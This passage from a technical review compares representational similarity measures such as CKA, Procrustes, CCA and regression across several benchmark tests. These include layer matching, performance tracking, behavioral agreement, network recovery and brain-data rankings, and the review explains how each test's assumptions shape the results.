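The test by Kornblith and colleagues, introduced earlier, assumes that a good measure should match each layer with the layer at the same depth in a copy of the network. For ten small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the results included:

| Measure | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression, both directions added | 45.4% |
| CKA without its denominator | 22.2% |
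| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 10.6% |

The third row shows how much CKA depends on its denominator. Without the denominator, a layer with large activations scores highly against almost any other layer.

The 45.4% regression result comes from adding the two one-way scores, so it doesn't show how well either would do alone. A one-way score favors layers with many directions when they are the source, and layers with few directions when they are the target. Adding the scores partly cancels these biases. Suppose the correct layer scores 0.7 each way, while a wider layer scores 0.9 as the source and 0.2 as the target. The wider layer has the higher source score, but the correct layer has the higher sum, 1.4 to 1.1. If the wider layer scored 0.6 as the target, its sum would be higher too, at 1.5.

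Regression was also at a disadvantage because Kornblith and colleagues scored it on the same inputs they used for fitting. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, suggest that overfitting could explain the poor results for regression and CCA. The network's first layers have 16 channels at 32×32 positions, or 16,384 units. Random activations from that many units would explain about a third of any target's variance across the 50,000 training images. The figure would be about 0.1% for the last hidden layer, which has only 64 units.

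In Balogh and Jelasity's version of the test, described earlier, regression did almost as well as CKA on ResNets.

Kornblith and colleagues also ran the test on transformers, with ten copies of an encoder trained to translate English into German. The encoder has 12 sublayers of equal width, and the comparison used 75,804 tokens (words or parts of words). The table gives the percentage of correct matches for activations taken after each of the four operations in a sublayer:

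| Measure | Layer normalization | Channel scaling | Attention or feed-forward | Residual addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| Linear regression, both directions added | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |

In the transformers, CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four positions, although it had done no better than guessing in the convolutional networks. Regression nearly matched CKA at the first position but did much worse at the last. The transformer layers all have the same width, and the tokens greatly outnumber the units, so much of CKA's lead in the convolutional networks probably came from differences in width and the limited number of images.

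The second column shows the effect of channel scaling, which multiplies each channel by a number learned in training. This changes the channels' variances but doesn't affect CCA, whose accuracy stays at 87.8%. CKA's accuracy rises by 17 percentage points, so the relative variances of the channels must help to identify a layer across copies.

### Tracking changes in performance

A layer's depth is only an indirect guide to what it does. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, instead proposed that a good measure should be sensitive to changes that affect a network's performance and insensitive to changes that don't. They compared CKA, Procrustes and projection-weighted CCA. They didn't test plain regression, but projection-weighted CCA is closely related to it.

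Two preliminary tests used BERT language encoders. In the first, projection-weighted CCA gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two encoders with different starting weights than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same encoder. CKA and Procrustes better distinguished a change of depth from a change of starting weights.

In the second test, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the weakest, and compared the result with the original. They counted a change as detected once the distance from the original exceeded the average distance between encoders with different starting weights. They also trained a linear classifier on the remaining components to label sentences as positive or negative. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletions, compared with 50% for guessing.

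| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did well in the first test but failed to detect a large loss of information in the second. Cloos and colleagues found the same weakness using synthetic data. For example, if the variances of BERT's 768 directions were proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, deleting the 97% with the lowest variance would leave 23 directions. The CKA between the original and reduced versions would still be 0.987, while their Procrustes similarity would be 0.72.

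Ding and colleagues then built a more general test. From a set of representations, they took the one with the highest accuracy as a reference. They computed how far each of the others was from it, both in accuracy and under each measure, and reported the rank correlation between the two. A measure scores well if it puts representations with similar accuracy close to the reference. The main results for language were:

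| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and layer | Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Starting weights and deleted components | Sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random seed in fine-tuning | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Random seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Random seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

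Ding and colleagues favor Procrustes because it was consistently close to the best measure. But it came first in only one of these rows, and its average over all the language tests was only slightly higher (0.58, against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for projection-weighted CCA). On images, Procrustes and CKA were about equal. They could not use projection-weighted CCA there because the layers had more units than there were images.

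The third row also casts doubt on the first preliminary test. That row compares 100 encoders that started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the random seed used for further training. Their accuracy was similar on ordinary sentence pairs but ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on the misleading pairs. Differences that looked like noise in the preliminary test can therefore matter for performance, and the measures partly detected them from ordinary sentences alone.

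#### A benchmark with six tests

Two networks can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether representational similarity tracks differences in individual outputs as well as in accuracy. The benchmark compares 24 measures on networks that process graphs, text or images, mostly at the last hidden layer.

Three more tests assume that networks trained in the same way should resemble one another more than networks trained differently. Depending on the test, the training differs in how many labels are random, how reliably an artificial shortcut reveals the label, or how heavily the inputs have been altered. The sixth test assumes that layers further apart in a network should be less similar.

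The next table shows where several measures placed among the 24, ordered by their median rank across tests:

| Measure | Graphs | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| Procrustes | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Linear regression | 14 | 13 | 10 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 22 | 17 | 16 |
| Jaccard similarity | 7 | 12 | 1 |

Jaccard similarity measures how much each input's ten nearest neighbors in one representation overlap with its ten nearest neighbors in the other. No measure did best in all three domains, and the performance of most measures varied a lot from test to test.

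Regression ranked in the middle overall but did well in some tests. When ResNet-18 networks were grouped by how much image alteration was used in training, regression separated the groups with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. CKA scored 0.90 and Procrustes 0.71. When the groups differed in how many labels were random, CKA scored 1.00, regression 0.91 and Procrustes 0.72.

The direction of the regression score is unclear, though, because the benchmark's formula equates R²(A→B) with R²(B→A). These two values would differ in case (a) from the earlier examples, where they would be 1 and 0.9. Klabunde and colleagues also tested GULP only with λ set to 0, which makes it a distance based on CCA. In that setting, it placed 20th, 19th and 12th.

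### Agreement in behavior

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, assume that networks with similar representations should also behave alike. They compared 19 representations from image classifiers on 20 sets of images, including sketches, distorted photographs, textures, flowers and faces. For each representation and image set, they trained a linear classifier and recorded its predictions and errors. They then measured how well each kind of similarity between representations tracked the similarity in behavior across pairs of networks:

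| Measure | Correlation with behavior |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Ridge regression, both directions averaged | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

To measure how well each method separates trained from untrained networks, Bo and colleagues took the average similarity between two trained networks, subtracted the average similarity between a trained and an untrained one, and divided by the typical spread of the scores. The result was 3.73 for Procrustes, 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for regression. They attribute regression's low result to its flexibility. A trained network can predict an untrained one well, and the similarity score stays high even after averaging the two directions.

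The untrained networks may account for much of the result of this comparison. The 19 representations include untrained versions of four architectures, so at least 60 of the 171 pairs combine a trained network with an untrained one. The two networks in such a pair behave very differently. A measure could therefore correlate well with behavior just by separating trained from untrained networks, even if it didn't distinguish trained networks that behave alike from those that don't.

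These results don't contradict the claim in *Contravariance Theory* that the choice of measure matters little for hard tasks. That claim covers networks that solve the task using most of their units, which untrained networks don't do. Recomputing the correlations for the trained networks alone would test the claim better.

CCA was also at a disadvantage because most of the trained representations had 2,048 units or more, while most of the image sets had 1,500 images or fewer. Without regularization or a reduction in the number of units, CCA gives a perfect score to any two layers that have more units than there are images.

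The choice of classifier matters too. With unlimited training images, an unpenalized linear classifier would do equally well on the two networks in case (c), which carry the same patterns at different strengths. CCA and regression also treat those networks as equivalent. With only a few hundred images, a classifier learns the strong patterns more easily, which favors measures that depend on variance. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that reading out the representations differently, such as from a few units at a time, could change the results.

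### Recovering a known network

Neuroscientists often treat the model that best predicts the brain as the best model of how the brain works. Researchers can test this inference by replacing the brain with an artificial network and checking whether the method identifies that network.

#### Identifying an architecture

In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) used six architectures, including convolutional networks, a recurrent network and a transformer. Each served in turn as the target, and all six served as candidate sources. The candidate with the target's architecture usually had different starting weights. A good measure should give that candidate the highest score.

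The conditions were much more favorable than in a real experiment. The target's activations had no noise, and the comparison used 3,000 of its units and 3,200 images. For each target layer, Han and colleagues fitted ridge regressions from every layer of each candidate, chose the penalty by cross-validation, and kept each candidate's best-scoring layer.

Regression identified the correct architecture for most target layers, but a different architecture had the highest median score for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and the recurrent network CORnet-S. CORnet-S best predicted some layers of ResNet18, which could lead a researcher to infer recurrent connections that ResNet18 doesn't have. Linear CKA always ranked the correct architecture first, although sometimes by a small margin. The margins were larger when CKA used all of the target's units.

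Han and colleagues then removed the correct architecture from the candidates and asked a broader question: is the target a convolutional network or a transformer? They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets. The two classes did not differ significantly for this many target layers:

| Target | Linear CKA | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (convolutional) | 1 layer | 3 layers |
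| ResNet34 (convolutional) | 7 layers | 6 layers |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 7 layers | 1 layer |

Regression did somewhat better overall here, so CKA's success in the first experiment doesn't carry over to the broader question. That question is closer to the one neuroscientists face, because no candidate model has exactly the brain's architecture.

The correct architecture was easier to identify with photographs and synthetic objects than with textures and noise, even in early layers. But the texture set had only 135 images, while the others had at least 3,000, so the number of images may explain part of the difference.

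#### Identifying the source of human-like judgments

Avitan and Golan ran a recovery test with realistic noise, using human judgments instead of neural recordings. In the THINGS dataset, people saw three photographs at a time and chose the odd one out. To predict their choices from a network with activations A, the researchers fitted a matrix of weights W and computed the similarities between photographs:

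$$S=(AW)(AW)^\top$$

The most similar pair of photographs is most likely to stay together, leaving the third as the odd one out. Like regression, this method can stretch and mix the source to fit the target. Its penalty shrinks W toward a multiple of the identity matrix, rather than toward zero as in ridge regression, so a strong penalty preserves the network's own geometry.

Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision networks to about 4.5 million human choices. Several predicted the choices almost as well as the variation between people allows, and none was significantly better than all the rest. They then used each fitted network to generate artificial choices that were as variable as people's. For each set of artificial choices, they refitted all 20 networks from scratch, including the one that had generated the set, and tested them on new images. If predictive accuracy identifies the right model,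 the network that generated the choices should predict them best.

| Artificial choices used for fitting | How often the correct network won |
|---|---|
| Thousands | Less than 20% |
| 100,000 | Less than 50% |
| 4.2 million | Less than 80% |

Guessing would be right 5% of the time. Reducing every network to its 500 strongest principal components didn't help, so the number of weights alone can't explain the errors. The errors were also systematic. One network, a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, often won on choices that other networks had generated.

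A network was harder to recover if fitting it to the human choices had changed its geometry a lot. A simple case suggests why. Suppose network A's animal pattern has to become ten times as strong to match human judgments, while network B's is already that strong. When the adjusted version of A generates the choices, the original A has to relearn the adjustment from noisy data, under a penalty that discourages large changes. B starts close to the right geometry, so it may predict the choices better than A. Networks with high effective dimensionality after fitting were also harder to recover.

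Restricting W made the correct network easier to identify but lowered accuracy on the human data. The least flexible version used each network's own geometry without any fitting, as CKA and RSA do. Avitan and Golan didn't test those indices as alternatives, and they caution that the trade-off may be more or less severe with neural recordings. Still, their results show that the wrong network can score higher than the right one on held-out prediction, even when data are plentiful.

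### Rankings against brain data

When the target is a real brain, researchers don't know which model should rank highest, but they can check whether different measures produce the same ranking. Soni, Srivastava and colleagues reported in 2024 that the rankings often differ, and that conclusions about which networks resemble the brain depend strongly on the measure.

Such reversals can happen easily because the models' scores differ so little. When Han and colleagues compared 15 networks with recordings from macaque visual cortex, the standard deviation of the regression scores was only 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in inferior temporal cortex. They also found that AlexNet predicted the brain about as well as it predicted another copy of AlexNet. But several very different architectures scored almost as well, so this result is weak evidence that AlexNet works like the brain.

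*How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) counts 51 metrics in Brain-Score, some based on neural recordings and others on behavior. A model's overall rank therefore depends on which metrics the benchmark includes and how it combines them.

Acosta, Conwell and colleagues instead check the measures against known anatomy. They assume that a good measure should reflect how the cortex is organized, and do so consistently across people. First-order metrics did best in their comparison. The term usually refers to methods that compare activations directly, such as regression, instead of comparing tables of similarities as RSA and CKA do. Ridge regression also distinguished human brain areas best in the study of inter-animal transforms described earlier. These results favor regression more than the behavioral test does, but they measure how well a method separates brain areas, not how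 well it identifies networks that behave alike.

### Changing how units are organized

All the experiments so far concern what a whole population of units represents. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) asked in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* whether the measures also detect a change in how that information is divided among the units.

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* distinguishes two ways of plotting the same activation matrix. In a decoding manifold, each point is an input, and two inputs are close if the units respond to them similarly. In an encoding manifold, each point is a unit, and two units are close if they respond similarly across inputs. The paper points out that two networks can have similar decoding manifolds even if one network's units form distinct clusters and the other's vary continuously.

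The animal and setting patterns, u₁ and u₂, give an exact example. Let network A have four units in two clusters, and let network B have units that mix the patterns in different proportions:

$$A=[u_1,\;u_1,\;u_2,\;u_2],\qquad B=\left[u_1,\;\tfrac{u_1+u_2}{\sqrt2},\;u_2,\;\tfrac{u_2-u_1}{\sqrt2}\right]$$

Both similarity tables equal 2u₁u₁ᵀ + 2u₂u₂ᵀ, so a rotation maps one network's representation onto the other's. CKA, Procrustes, CCA and regression in both directions all give a score of 1. Soft matching, which pairs individual units, gives an average correlation of 0.85 because only half of A's units can have an exact partner.

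In an experiment on handwritten digits, Bertram and colleagues changed how the units clustered by adding a term to the training objective. RSA, CKA and a Procrustes R² showed no statistically significant change. But the altered networks differed from the originals in how their connections were organized, how well they performed on unusual inputs, and which inputs or units their outputs depended on.

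The difference in robustness matters most for the comparisons above, because it means the measures failed to detect a change in performance as well as in organization. Ding and colleagues found a similar weakness in their last two language tests, where none of the measures tracked accuracy on unusual inputs well. The lack of a significant change doesn't prove that the scores were identical, and these were small networks on an easy task. Bertram and colleagues recommend also comparing encoding manifolds, using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares two sets of points by the distances within each set.

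### How the assumptions decide the results

The contests disagree partly because they count different things as success:

| Test | Assumption about a good measure | What affects the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Layer matching | It pairs layers at the same depth | Layer width and the number of inputs |
| Performance | It tracks differences in accuracy | Whether depth, weak components or random seeds vary |
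| Training groups | It separates networks trained differently | The type of network and the training change |
| Behavior | It tracks agreement in predictions and errors | The classifier and the presence of untrained networks |
| Recovery | It identifies the network behind the data | Noise, the flexibility of the map and the set of candidates |
| Unit organization | It detects a change in how units cluster | Whether the measure ignores rotations |

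Some of these assumptions conflict even for the same pair of networks. For example, if two copies of BERT differ only in their random seeds, a low similarity between their corresponding layers is a mistake in a layer-matching test. In the test with misleading sentence pairs, it is correct if one copy handles those pairs much better than the other.

The recovery and behavioral tests also conflict when a convolutional network and a transformer make similar errors. A good measure should tell the two networks apart in the recovery test, because their architectures differ, but rate them as similar in the behavioral test. Among the measures Bo and colleagues compared, soft matching separated the two architecture families best, with an average score of 1.61 on the scale used above for trained and untrained networks. The best behavioral metric scored 0.61. Separating architectures this well would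 help soft matching in the recovery test but count against it in the behavioral one.
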